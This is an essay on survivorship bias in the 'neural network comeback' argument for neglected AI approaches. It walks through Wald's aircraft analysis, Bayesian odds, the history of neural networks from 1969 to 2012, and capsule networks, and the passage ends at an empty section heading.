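# Survivorship bias and the neural network comeback: what it says about other neglected approaches to AI

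## The argument from the neural network comeback and the bias it risks

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples, and nearly every prominent AI system of the 2020s uses them. For much of the period between 1969 and 2012, most AI researchers thought they were a dead end. Their comeback is among the best-known stories in the field, and people who work on other unfashionable approaches often cite it as a reason to take those approaches more seriously. The forecast in this comeback argument is based on a single famous success, which exposes it to an error statisticians call survivorship bias.

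### What a neural network is

A neural network consists of many simple units called nodes, usually arranged in layers. According to the MIT News primer *Explained*, a node receives a number over each incoming connection, multiplies it by that connection's weight, and adds up the results. It sends the sum to the next layer only if the sum passes a threshold.

Training is the search for good weights. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a newsletter history of the revival, uses handwritten digits as its example. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel and puts out ten probabilities, one for each digit. The weights start at random, so the early answers are guesses. For each picture of a two, training strengthens the connections that push the network towards "2" and weakens those that push it towards other digits. After enough labelled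 pictures, the network also recognises twos it hasn't seen before. In a network with several layers, it is hard to know which way to adjust a connection in the middle. Backpropagation, the method that made this practical, starts from the last layer, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would help or hurt, and carries the calculation back one layer at a time.

The programmer never writes down what a two looks like. Many researchers disliked this because nobody could tell from the weights what a network had learned, and around 2000 the field moved to support vector machines, a rival method with cleaner mathematics. The field turned back to neural networks in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

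### The argument in premises

1. Most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for decades.
2. Neural networks then succeeded, on a scale that few of those researchers foresaw.
3. Most AI researchers dismiss approach X today.
4. So X deserves better odds than its critics give it.

People are making versions of this argument today. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues compared neuromorphic computing (chips and algorithms modelled on the brain) with deep learning (the modern name for neural networks with many layers). They wrote that both fields "endured long periods of limited success", and that theirs is on the cusp of an "AlexNet moment". François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the laboratory Ndea in January 2025 to work on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits given examples. The team compares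 the state of program synthesis with that of deep learning in 2012, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Chollet was much more cautious about the chance of a breakthrough, calling it no more than "small but real". The history in Understanding AI ends with an even milder version of the argument, that the field will need stubborn nonconformists again if today's methods stop producing progress.

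The argument is invalid as it stands because premises 1 and 2 concern one approach and premise 3 concerns another. An advocate could connect them with either of two claims. The ambitious claim is that long dismissal is a good sign, more common among approaches that eventually succeed than among those that fail. The cautious claim is that dismissal is a weaker bad sign than critics suppose, since experts have been badly wrong before. People who cite the comeback seldom specify which claim they mean, though the choice determines how strong a conclusion the argument can support.

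### Approach, neglect and payoff

An approach here is a family of methods built on one central idea about how to get intelligent behaviour out of a machine. Neural networks are an approach, and AlexNet is one system within it. How broadly we define the family affects the result. The networks that fell from favour after 1969 had a single layer of adjustable weights, and in that form they never came back. Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT News that their limitations more or less vanish once a network has two layers. Premises 1 and 2 are about the same thing only if "neural networks" covers both the machine that critics attacked and the much larger one that succeeded.

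A reader made a related point in a comment on the newsletter history, arguing that the conventional wisdom had been right all along because the ingredients of AlexNet did not work until someone combined them. If so, the people who "dismissed" neural networks in premise 1 may have judged the networks of their day correctly and been wrong only about their future.

A neglected approach is a line of AI research that receives far less money and attention than the dominant one. The size of the gap varies, so it needs to be stated for each case. Because neglect is relative, a neglected approach can still be growing. Kudithipudi and colleagues, for example, describe research and start-up investment in neuromorphic computing as rising at unprecedented levels. Neglect also differs from dismissal, which is researchers' low opinion of an approach's prospects. The two usually go together, but researchers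 can think well of an idea that still goes unfunded.

"Succeeded" in premise 2 needs the same care. There are four grades of payoff:

- **Took over the field.** Most work in AI now uses the approach, as it uses neural networks.
- **Became a component.** The approach does a necessary job inside systems built mainly on something else. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, describes how game-playing programs search through possible moves while neural networks propose and score them. The basic idea of that search dates from the 1960s.
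- **Found a niche.** The approach is the method of choice for some narrow job. Neural networks were themselves at this grade in the 1990s, when LeCun's system at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States.
- **None of these.**

A grade holds only as of a given date. The cheque reader shows this, since anyone grading neural networks in 1998 would have graded them "niche". Grading outcomes separately also helps avoid a common mistake. Evidence that dismissed ideas often become components of other systems is only weak evidence that one of them will take over, yet advocates who cite neural networks are appealing to an example of an idea taking over.

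### Wald and the missing aircraft

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing a lesson from successes without counting the failures that looked the same. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives the example of mutual funds. The average performance of funds now on sale overstates how well the industry has done, because the funds that did badly have closed or merged and dropped out of the data.

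Most people learn about survivorship bias through a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In the story, American bombers return with many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so the military wants to armour the fuselage. Wald tells them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there are the ones that did not return, and the military takes his advice.

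In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of eight memoranda from 1943, Wald (1980) estimated how likely a hit on each part of a plane was to bring it down, given records only of the planes that returned. He showed that those records were not enough to do this. If all the hits on the returning planes are in one area and none are in another, enemy fire may never reach the second area, or every plane hit there may go down. The returning planes would look the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, one needs to know how hits spread over a plane before any losses. Wald suggested working this out from the known scatter of the guns or from test firing with dummy bullets.

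He then worked through a hypothetical mission, using each part's share of the exposed area as its share of all hits. Of 400 planes, 359 return, carrying 202 hits between them. From the numbers that return with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, Wald calculated that a plane survives a single hit with probability 0.85. For any one part, the formula is:

chance of surviving a hit there = 0.85 × (the part's share of hits on returning planes ÷ the part's share of the area)

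The engines make up 26.9 per cent of the area but have only 19.3 per cent of the hits on returning planes (39 hits), while the fuselage makes up 34.6 per cent of the area and has 38.6 per cent of the hits (78). A hit on the engines therefore has a 39 per cent chance of bringing the plane down, compared with 5 per cent for a hit on the fuselage. Putting armour where the returning planes had the most holes would have protected the fuselage instead of the more vulnerable engines.

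The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, checked the sources for the Wald story and found almost nothing beyond the memoranda and two vague mentions in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the group. He called most of the rest plausible reconstruction and added that Wald gave the military no advice about what to do. This is slightly too strong, since the final memorandum notes that its results can guide the placing of armour. Casselman softened his verdict in a postscript after a colleague pointed him to a later note in which Wallis recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Wallis's note supports the account of the mistake and its correction, though he wrote it some 37 years afterwards, but no witness describes a confrontation or generals changing their minds. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced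 the familiar picture of a plane covered in red dots to the designer Cameron Moll, who around 2005 put fictitious dots on the outline of what he took for a commercial aircraft.

The comeback argument risks survivorship bias because it starts from an approach that recovered. Neural networks succeeded after a long period of dismissal, which makes dismissal look like part of what leads to success. Approaches that never recovered were also dismissed, but few people tell their stories. *The Missing Interdiscipline*, by Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, surveys more than forty works on the history of machine learning. It finds that the popular histories come mostly from practitioners, who rely on personal anecdotes and overemphasize the events they took part in. Practitioners whose approaches failed have less reason to write such a history.

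Wald also had better data than any forecaster of AI, because he knew how many planes had set out and how many were lost. No comparable record of AI approaches exists, and estimates of how often abandoned ones return depend heavily on which cases the forecaster counts.

### What dismissal does to the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its odds form it reads:

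odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the evidence is among successes than among failures. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of success, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose that researchers dismissed ten approaches for twenty years, and that one succeeded and nine did not. The base rate of success, meaning the share of comparable past cases that succeeded, is one in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. A forecaster then learns that approach X, drawn from this group, was dismissed for twenty years. That is true of every success (one out of one) and every failure (nine out of nine), so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1 and the odds on X stay at 1 to 9. Someone who had heard only about the one success would be wrong to raise the odds, even with the facts of that case right.

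That example is deliberately neutral. In practice, critics treat dismissal as evidence against an approach, which is reasonable, since experts presumably reject bad ideas more often than good ones. A larger invented example shows how the comeback can affect their view. Suppose that out of a hundred approaches, ten succeeded and ninety failed, and that researchers had dismissed all ninety failures.

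| Successes that researchers had dismissed | Likelihood ratio | Odds on a dismissed approach | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | none | 0% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 1 to 90 | about 1% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 1 to 18 | about 5% |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The top row of the table represents the view that a long-dismissed approach cannot succeed, and one comeback is enough to refute it. Each further comeback moves the estimate down the table. This cautious version of the argument is sound, but it never raises a dismissed approach's chance of success above 10 per cent, the chance it would be given if nobody knew its reputation. A higher estimate would require the ambitious version to be true, with dismissal more common among the successes than among the failures. If researchers had dismissed nine of the ten successes but only 45 of the ninety failures, for example, the ratio would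 be 1.8 and the odds 1 to 5. The story of neural networks cannot establish that such a difference exists, because it supplies one entry for the column of successes and none for the column of failures.

Advocates can make a stronger case by pointing to something more specific than an approach's dismissal. Kudithipudi and colleagues, for example, argue that neuromorphic computing may be waiting for the right hardware, as neural networks waited for fast graphics chips. This is separate evidence, and its likelihood ratio could be well above 1, but estimating that ratio also requires counting the failed approaches that were waiting for better hardware.

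The comeback does prove that an approach can succeed after long dismissal. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun said an idea can take up to thirty years to reach practical use, and gave deep learning as his example. Thirty years without success therefore doesn't prove that an approach is finished. This refutes a critic who gives X no chance, but one who already gives it a one-in-ten chance can accept the whole history of neural networks without changing that estimate.

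People who make the comeback argument often add two further ideas, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up because one ingredient is missing or nobody tries, and is realized quickly once this changes. Someone who believes there is an overhang expects X to arrive eventually, and to do so suddenly. The second is a persistence narrative, in which a researcher keeps to an unpopular idea for years and is proved right. The Wall Street Journal's *He’s Been Right About AI for 40 Years* (2025) cast LeCun in that role just as he was breaking with the field again, this time over large language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun had not always been right and had not been alone. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made a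 smaller claim for himself in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he is content to be out of step with his field for decades because "occasionally I have been proved right in the past".

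## Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

Neural networks fell out of favour twice. The first decline began in the 1960s and lasted until about 1986, when a new training method started a boom. The second lasted from the mid-1990s to 2012. The phrase "dismissed for decades" combines these periods, although researchers lost interest for different reasons and did very different amounts of work on neural networks in each.

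### What Minsky and Papert proved

Most neural networks of the 1960s were perceptrons, a design by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A perceptron runs many small tests on an image, multiplies each result by a weight, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights. In *Perceptrons*, the MIT researchers Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that there are some questions such a machine cannot answer, no matter how long it is trained.

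One of their theorems concerns telling whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose that each test sees only a small region, and take a long figure with two possible shapes at each end. The figure is in one piece after a change to either end alone, and in separate pieces after a change to both ends or to neither. Let *s* be the perceptron's total for the unchanged figure minus the threshold, and let *a* and *b* be the amounts that a change to the left end and a change to the right end add to it. No single test sees both ends, so the two effects simply add up. Correct answers require that:

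- *s* ≤ 0 (no change, separate pieces)
- *s* + *a* > 0 (left end changed, one piece)
- *s* + *b* > 0 (right end changed, one piece)
- *s* + *a* + *b* ≤ 0 (both ends changed, separate pieces)

Since *s* is not positive, *b* must be positive for *s* + *b* to exceed zero. But then *s* + *a* + *b* is larger than *s* + *a*, which is already above zero. The perceptron will therefore wrongly classify the last figure as connected for any choice of weights.

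The same sums, with two on-off inputs in place of the two ends, show that a single layer of weights cannot compute whether two inputs differ, which logicians call the "exclusive or" problem. In a 1988 study of the field, DARPA, the American military research agency, gave this limitation as the reason it had largely dropped neural networks in favour of symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. That decision mattered a great deal because DARPA supplied about 75 per cent of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974, according to a figure cited in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991).

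Researchers already knew that a second layer of weights removes this limit. Yuxi Liu's *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (2024) points out that a 1943 paper had proved that layered networks can compute any logical function, and that Minsky had described such networks in his doctoral thesis. But in 1969 nobody had a good general method for training the extra layers. Geoffrey Hinton said in an oral history interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024) that the book never showed that such a method was impossible, though it implied that nobody would find one. Papert later conceded in *One AI or Many?*, published in The Daily Papert, that the book had demonstrated "something much less" than the death of the approach, and that it had misleadingly suggested that single-layer networks were the central issue.

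Experience also supported Minsky and Papert's case. They estimated that as many as a hundred groups had tried perceptrons, with generally disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the tasks got harder, and making them bigger seldom helped much. Several groups had given up before the book came out. Yuxi Liu (2024), in the companion piece *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, dates the start of the decline to about 1965, as the main research centres began moving to other work. The book probably hastened a decline already under way, and it was largely right about the machines of the day.

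### Backpropagation and the boom of the late 1980s

In the 1960s, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford was one of several that tried to train two layers at once. Widrow recalled that they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

Backpropagation works out the slope of the error for each weight, meaning how fast the error rises as that weight rises. Take a chain of one input, one middle node and one output, in which each node passes on exactly what it receives. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 2, so the middle node holds 0.5 and the output is 1. The right answer is 0. If the error is half the square of the difference, its slope at the output equals the difference, which is 1. The calculation then runs backwards:

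1. Slope for the second weight = slope at the output × value of the middle node = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
2. Slope at the middle node = slope at the output × second weight = 1 × 2 = 2
3. Slope for the first weight = slope at the middle node × input = 2 × 1 = 2

Both weights have positive slopes, so training lowers both, the first by four times as much as the second. Moving each weight by a tenth of its slope gives weights of 0.3 and 1.95 and an output of 0.585, which is closer to 0. Because each layer reuses the slopes from the layer above it, one backward sweep calculates the slope for every weight in the network, while testing millions of weights one at a time would be far too slow.

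In a real network, each node also applies a nonlinear function to its input, and the calculation multiplies by the slope of that function. Widrow's nodes jumped from one value to another, so the slope was zero on either side of the jump. Multiplying by zero leaves nothing to guide changes to the weights further back, so backpropagation needs nodes that respond smoothly.

Paul Werbos worked out the method at Harvard in the early 1970s but found little support for it, and by Liu's account he did not publish it until 1982. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*. Hinton had put off trying it for about three years, partly because he preferred a design of his own and partly because he expected training to get stuck at mediocre solutions that no small change would improve. In the 2024 interview he called this fear a myth that survived in symbolic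 AI because nobody checked it, but his own earlier recollections, quoted by Liu, show that he had believed it too.

The field then grew quickly. Olazaran cites an estimate that the number of researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. The first of the new meetings, in 1985, drew 60 people, and a conference in 1988 drew 2,200. By the end of 1990, about 300 companies were selling neural network products. Courses at places such as Caltech had to turn away graduate students, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*.

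NETtalk, a system that learned to pronounce English text, caused excitement. After about twelve hours of computing, it was 95 per cent accurate on the words in its training set and 78 per cent accurate on new text. DECtalk, a commercial system with hand-written rules, did better, but it had taken years to build, while NETtalk took a summer. DARPA's own study had proposed spending $390 million on neural networks over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months. Its deputy director of research called even this a gamble, since small networks had produced small results and no theory showed that large ones would do better.

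### The second decline and the return

In the second decline, networks that could read digits did badly on larger and more complex pictures, and many researchers moved to support vector machines. No single book or public quarrel marked this decline. Timothy B. Lee, who wrote the Understanding AI history, took an AI course at Princeton in 2008 and came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater.

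Networks with many layers were hard to train even with backpropagation, partly because the error signal tended to fade on its way back through the layers. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues introduced layer-by-layer pretraining to get round this. The first layer learns to pick out regularities in the raw data, without labels, and each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it. A final round of training adjusts all the layers together, starting from much better weights than random ones.

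Speech recognition was the first large field to change. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, used neural networks for the acoustic model, the part of a speech recogniser that interprets sound. Hinton told Galanos that their networks were "only slightly better" than the existing technology. But other companies and laboratories had been refining that technology for many years. Thomas Haigh's history *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, relays an account that Hinton and two students, working on a project at Microsoft, took a few months to match a system the company had been developing for more than a decade. By 2012 Google had put neural networks into speech recognition on Android phones.

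The 2012 ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its main measure, the top-5 error, was the share of photographs for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton reported a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent for their network, AlexNet, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The previous year's winner had barely improved on the winner of 2010.

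AlexNet contained few new ideas. LeCun had described a network in 1998 with seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, and AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Both were convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of the picture. A computer-vision researcher interviewed in *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) recalled that someone at the announcement asked LeCun whether the winning models differed fundamentally from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and that LeCun replied they were exactly the same. AlexNet did not even use pretraining, the advance that had revived interest six years earlier.

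### How neglected was the field?

Hinton said that when he was a graduate student at Edinburgh in the 1970s, everybody except David Willshaw, another neural network researcher, told him he was wasting his time. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had worked on neural networks but gave them up around the time Hinton arrived.

Other evidence supports Hinton's account of AI departments. Haigh found that neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s. But Edinburgh was a centre of symbolic AI, so a student there would have met more sceptics than usual. Work on machine learning also continued in pattern recognition, a largely separate research community, much of it in engineering schools. Even in Hinton's own account, some people were more welcoming. The philosopher Aaron Sloman took him seriously and later gave him a job. Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, thought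 neural networks were nonsense but was glad that Carnegie Mellon had one person working on them.

The word "neglected" fits the second decline much less well. The standard AI textbook of 1995 devoted one of its 27 chapters to neural networks. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built the Bell Labs digit reader into its commercial cheque-reading machines. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon and colleagues compared citations to 106,278 publications on neural networks with citations to 65,522 on symbolic AI, and found neural networks clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

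That comparison makes neural networks look stronger than they were. Symbolic AI was itself in decline by then, and the search terms for the two collections do not include support vector machines, the rival that was winning. The terms would also have picked up work by engineers who used neural networks as a ready-made tool and did no research on them. NIPS, a conference that began in 1987 with neural networks as a main subject, received 650 submissions in 2001 and 1,105 in 2009, according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*. Those figures cover every kind of machine learning, so they do not show how much neural network research grew.

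None of these figures measures grants or jobs, where the low opinion of neural networks could have done the most damage. They do show that the field kept publishing and selling a product while its reputation was poor. One of Norvig's interviewers, quoted in Liu's scrapbook, recalled the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller saying in about 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but that they were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. An approach that experts are equally dismissive of, but that has no working systems and only a handful of researchers, has more in common with the neural networks of 1975, 37 years before AlexNet.

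### What was missing, and who supplied it

Computing power came from outside the field. Peter Norvig, who later became a research director at Google, heard Hinton speak at Berkeley around 1981 and built a neural network with fellow students. It learned "exclusive or", but on their first real problem it ran for two days without reaching an answer, and they gave up. Norvig thinks computing power was probably the biggest difference between then and the 2010s, and that modern machines would have finished the job in about five seconds.

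Neural network researchers tried to build their own hardware. Rosenblatt's last big machine, Tobermory, filled a room and held 12,000 weights, but by the time he completed it in 1967, an ordinary digital computer could simulate such networks faster. Bell Labs later worked on special neural network chips. The solution eventually came from graphics processors, chips that draw many parts of a video game scene at once. Nvidia opened them to other uses in 2006 with a programming platform called CUDA. Its chief executive had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind, but backpropagation also splits easily into small calculations that can run side by side. AlexNet trained on two of these cards, hundreds of times faster than it would have on a conventional processor. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for this kind of luck, in which an idea wins because it suits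 the available machines.

Labelled data also came mostly from outside neural network research. Fei-Fei Li, who worked in computer vision and was hardly thinking about neural networks, created ImageNet to collect pictures of almost every kind of object. Her team found pictures through web search and at first expected labelling them to take more than 18 years. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, cut that to two years. The collection reached 14 million images, which would have been very expensive to assemble in the early 1990s.

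The field's own researchers developed training methods such as convolutional networks and pretraining, and they made backpropagation widely known. They also found smaller improvements, such as dropout, which switches off random nodes during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Norvig regards these later refinements as minor compared with the growth in computing power. Liu similarly doubts that researchers could have done much with backpropagation on the computers of the 1970s. If they are right, more money for neural network research in 1975 would have brought the breakthrough forward by less than the field's supporters might suppose, because the computers it needed did not yet exist.

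### What a forecaster could have seen

Three signs of neural networks' promise appeared at different times before AlexNet. The earliest was a working niche product. From 1996 anyone could see that neural networks were good enough for banks to rely on. A niche product shows that a method works on something, but it is a weak predictor of later success. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, had many customers in the 1980s before their market collapsed.

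Gains with scale were harder to see. Perceptrons had mostly failed to improve with size, DARPA was guessing about the benefits of scale in 1988, and the move to larger pictures in the 1990s went badly. A forecaster reviewing this history in 2000 would have had good reason to doubt that bigger networks were the answer. The evidence changed once graphics processors made large networks faster to train. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Lugano used these processors to train plain backpropagation networks with many large layers, and set a record on a standard test of handwritten digits.

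The easing bottleneck was the most useful of the three, because a forecaster could track it without having a view on neural networks. Gamers were paying for faster graphics chips every year, whether or not anyone in AI wanted them. Cheaper computing helps every method to some extent, so the forecaster would also have needed to ask which methods could use graphics chips. Hinton publicly answered that question in 2009, when he told about a thousand machine-learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards.

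The 2009 speech results were striking because they showed rapid progress for little effort, but such progress would have been a less reliable guide. NETtalk had also made rapid progress for little effort in the 1980s, and anyone who concluded from it that neural networks were about to take over would have been about 25 years early. A product, gains from size and suitable cheap hardware were all in place only by about 2010, which gave a forecaster roughly two years' warning. Even then, the combination was easy to miss. Li, who ran the contest that AlexNet won, recalled that most people in her field still saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

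## Capsule networks

A capsule network is a neural network for recognising images in which small groups of nodes, called capsules, each describe an object or part of an object. The idea is a useful test of the comeback argument because Geoffrey Hinton championed both capsule networks and the neural networks that won in 2012. He believed in both when most of his colleagues did not, and he argued for them in similar ways, from how the brain seems to work and from weaknesses in the dominant method.

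In a 2017 interview, before the best-known capsule paper came out, Hinton said that he had an idea he really believed in, that "nobody else believes it", and that reviewers kept rejecting his papers about it. He said he was back in a position he was used to and intended to keep pushing. That November, with the paper out, he told the *New York Times* that "History is going to repeat itself", then added "I think", according to the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017).

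In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) compared capsules with the recurrent networks of speech recognition around 2000, which read a sequence one item at a time. They thought capsules were better in principle but would probably need "a lot more small insights" to beat a highly developed rival.

Capsules were neglected only briefly at first. Hinton had a team at Google working on them, and the 2017 paper prompted a great deal of follow-up research, according to Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*. But Levi and van der Wilk (2025) wrote in *SynDaCaTE* that capsules had "largely been forgotten" in favour of other designs. Most of the neglect therefore came after many groups had tried the idea, much as many groups had tried perceptrons before 1969.

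### What pooling throws away

Many convolutional networks, including AlexNet, use max-pooling, which keeps only a feature detector's strongest response in each small neighbourhood of the picture. The network then has a record that the feature is present, but no longer has its exact position. Each detector also outputs a single number, which can't also represent the feature's angle or size. Losing the exact position does little harm when a whole digit shifts by a pixel or two. It matters more for a face, because two eyes, a nose and a mouth make a face only if they are arranged correctly.

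Sabour and her co-authors also thought that convolutional networks handle new viewpoints inefficiently. Suppose a network needs a separate detector for each of ten angles. Covering ten sizes as well takes 100 detectors, and adding ten amounts of slant takes 1,000. The alternative is to train on pictures of every combination, but the number of pictures grows just as fast.

A capsule instead stores angle, size and position as numbers. The network can then learn how a part relates to its whole, and that relationship stays the same from any viewpoint. For example, a nose is in the middle of a face however the face is tilted.

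### Routing by agreement

The 2017 design passes information from one layer of capsules to the next in five steps:

1. Each capsule puts out a vector, a short list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length stands for the probability that the part is in the picture, and its direction stands for properties such as position and angle.
2. For every capsule in the next layer, the lower capsule multiplies its vector by a separate grid of learned weights. The result is a prediction of what the higher capsule's vector should be if the part belongs to that whole.
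3. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions it receives, after multiplying each one by a coupling weight. The coupling weights leaving any one lower capsule sum to 1, and at first they are all equal.
4. A squashing function shortens the total without changing its direction. A total of length *L* comes out with length *L*² ÷ (1 + *L*²), so a length of 0.1 becomes 0.01, a length of 1 becomes 0.5 and a length of 3 becomes 0.9.
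5. The network measures how well each prediction agrees with the squashed total. It multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors, adds up the products, and adds the result to a running score for that connection. Higher scores bring higher coupling weights, and the process returns to step 3.

Take a drawing that contains a circle and a triangle. The circle could be an eye or a wheel, and the triangle could be a nose or part of a car. Each shape makes one prediction about a face and one about a car:

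| Higher capsule | Prediction from the circle | Prediction from the triangle | Total with coupling weights of 0.5 | Length after squashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.8 |
| Car | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The two shapes agree about the face and contradict each other about the car. The squashed face vector is (0.8, 0), so its agreement with each face prediction is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 1.6. Both face connections now have a score of 1.6, and both car connections stay at 0. The formula for the new coupling weight to the face is:

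*e*^1.6 ÷ (*e*^1.6 + *e*^0) = 4.95 ÷ 5.95 = 0.83

That leaves 0.17 for the car. In the next round the face's total is 0.83 × 2 + 0.83 × 2, or about 3.3, which squashes to 0.92. The network's confidence that the image shows a face has risen because two parts independently predicted the same face.

Backpropagation sets the grids of weights during training, but the network computes new coupling weights for every picture. If all goes well, the strong couplings form a tree for that picture, called a parse tree, in which strokes belong to eyes and eyes to a face. Producing these trees is the main thing capsules are meant to do.

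### Results in 2017 and 2019

The main test was MNIST, which has 60,000 small images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The capsule network got 0.25 per cent of the test digits wrong, against 0.39 per cent for a convolutional network with over four times as many weights. That is a difference of about 14 digits. Routing explains only part of this improvement, because an additional network learned to redraw each digit from its capsule's vector. Without the redrawing, three rounds of routing (0.35 per cent wrong) did no better than one round (0.34 per cent), in which all the coupling weights stay equal.

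Routing helped more with overlapping digits. Sabour and colleagues laid one digit over another so that the boxes around them overlapped by 80 per cent on average. The capsule network's error rate was 5.2 per cent with three rounds of routing and 7.5 per cent with one, while a convolutional network's was 8.1 per cent. In a third test, on affNIST, the digits were rotated, stretched and slanted in ways that were absent from both networks' training data. The capsule network got 79 per cent right and the convolutional network 66 per cent.

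Capsule networks found photographs harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, a combination of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6 per cent, about as good as the first convolutional networks tested on it some years earlier. According to the paper, capsules work best when they can account for everything in an image, and the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 vary too much for that.

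Two years later Hinton's group published a version that has no routing loop and learns without labels (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019, *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*). Its first stage finds parts and redraws the image from learned templates such as pen strokes. Its second stage looks for objects that would predict where those parts are. Because predictions run from wholes to parts, the network no longer has to sort through many conflicting predictions from parts about wholes.

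Hinton explained the change in an interview published by Synced as *Geoffrey Hinton Discusses His Latest Research and the Future of AI*. The group had expected to get the original capsules working easily. But a circle might be an eye, a wheel or a doorknob, so the network makes predictions for every possibility, and nearly all are wrong. Routing was supposed to send the wrong predictions elsewhere, which proved complicated. The new version used a Set Transformer, from the same family of networks as today's language models. These networks rely on self-attention, in which each item in a set adjusts its vector based on the others. If a circle is next to a triangle in the right place for a nose, the circle's vector becomes more eye-like before the network uses it to make any prediction.

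Kosiorek and his co-authors scored the new network by sorting the images into ten clusters, based on which object capsules were active, and matching each cluster to a class. Accuracy was 98.7 per cent on MNIST, level with the best methods that learn without labels, and 55 per cent on photographs of house numbers. On CIFAR-10 it was only 25 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for clustering the raw pixels and 58 per cent for the best rival method. Backgrounds were again a problem, and the fixed templates were too simple for real objects.

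The new network also depended heavily on the Set Transformer. When the team replaced it with a plain network, accuracy on shifted MNIST digits fell from 98.7 to 36.3 per cent, the largest drop from any change they tested.

### Chips, software and the number of weights

One explanation for the stall is that capsules do not suit the machines researchers use to train neural networks. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), the Google researchers Barham and Isard argued that hardware and software had evolved together around a few large, finely tuned routines, which made unusual ideas hard to try. They had run into this problem in their own work on capsules.

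Graphics processors and similar chips are fast only if the software divides up the work well, which is difficult even for ordinary convolution. Engineers therefore put most of their effort into the few routines that popular networks need, and capsule layers need different ones. Barham and Isard found that capsule code ran poorly on these chips, though it ran reasonably well on ordinary processors. Tools that write new routines automatically were of limited help. When one was tried on ordinary convolution, its code was still eight times too slow after an hour's search. The fastest solution for capsules was to rearrange the data to fit existing routines, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

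Better software would not remove all of the computational burden, because the original design needs a very large number of weights. Each capsule has a separate grid of weights for every capsule in the next layer. With *n* capsules in each layer and *d* numbers in each capsule, two adjacent layers need *n*² × *d*² weights, or 2.56 million for 100 capsules of 16 numbers. Self-attention applies the same few grids to every item, so its number of weights grows only with *d*², which is 256 here.

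The difference becomes enormous for large pictures. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculated that the 2017 design would need about 44 billion weights in its routing layer for ImageNet-sized pictures, while the whole of AlexNet had 60 million. A deeper convolutional front end that passes on fewer capsules avoids this problem, and Mitterreiter's team used one in their own experiments. Venkataraman (2020) argued that capsules might represent images better than convolutional networks do, but conceded that most capsule models did not scale well to many layers.

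### Does routing do its job?

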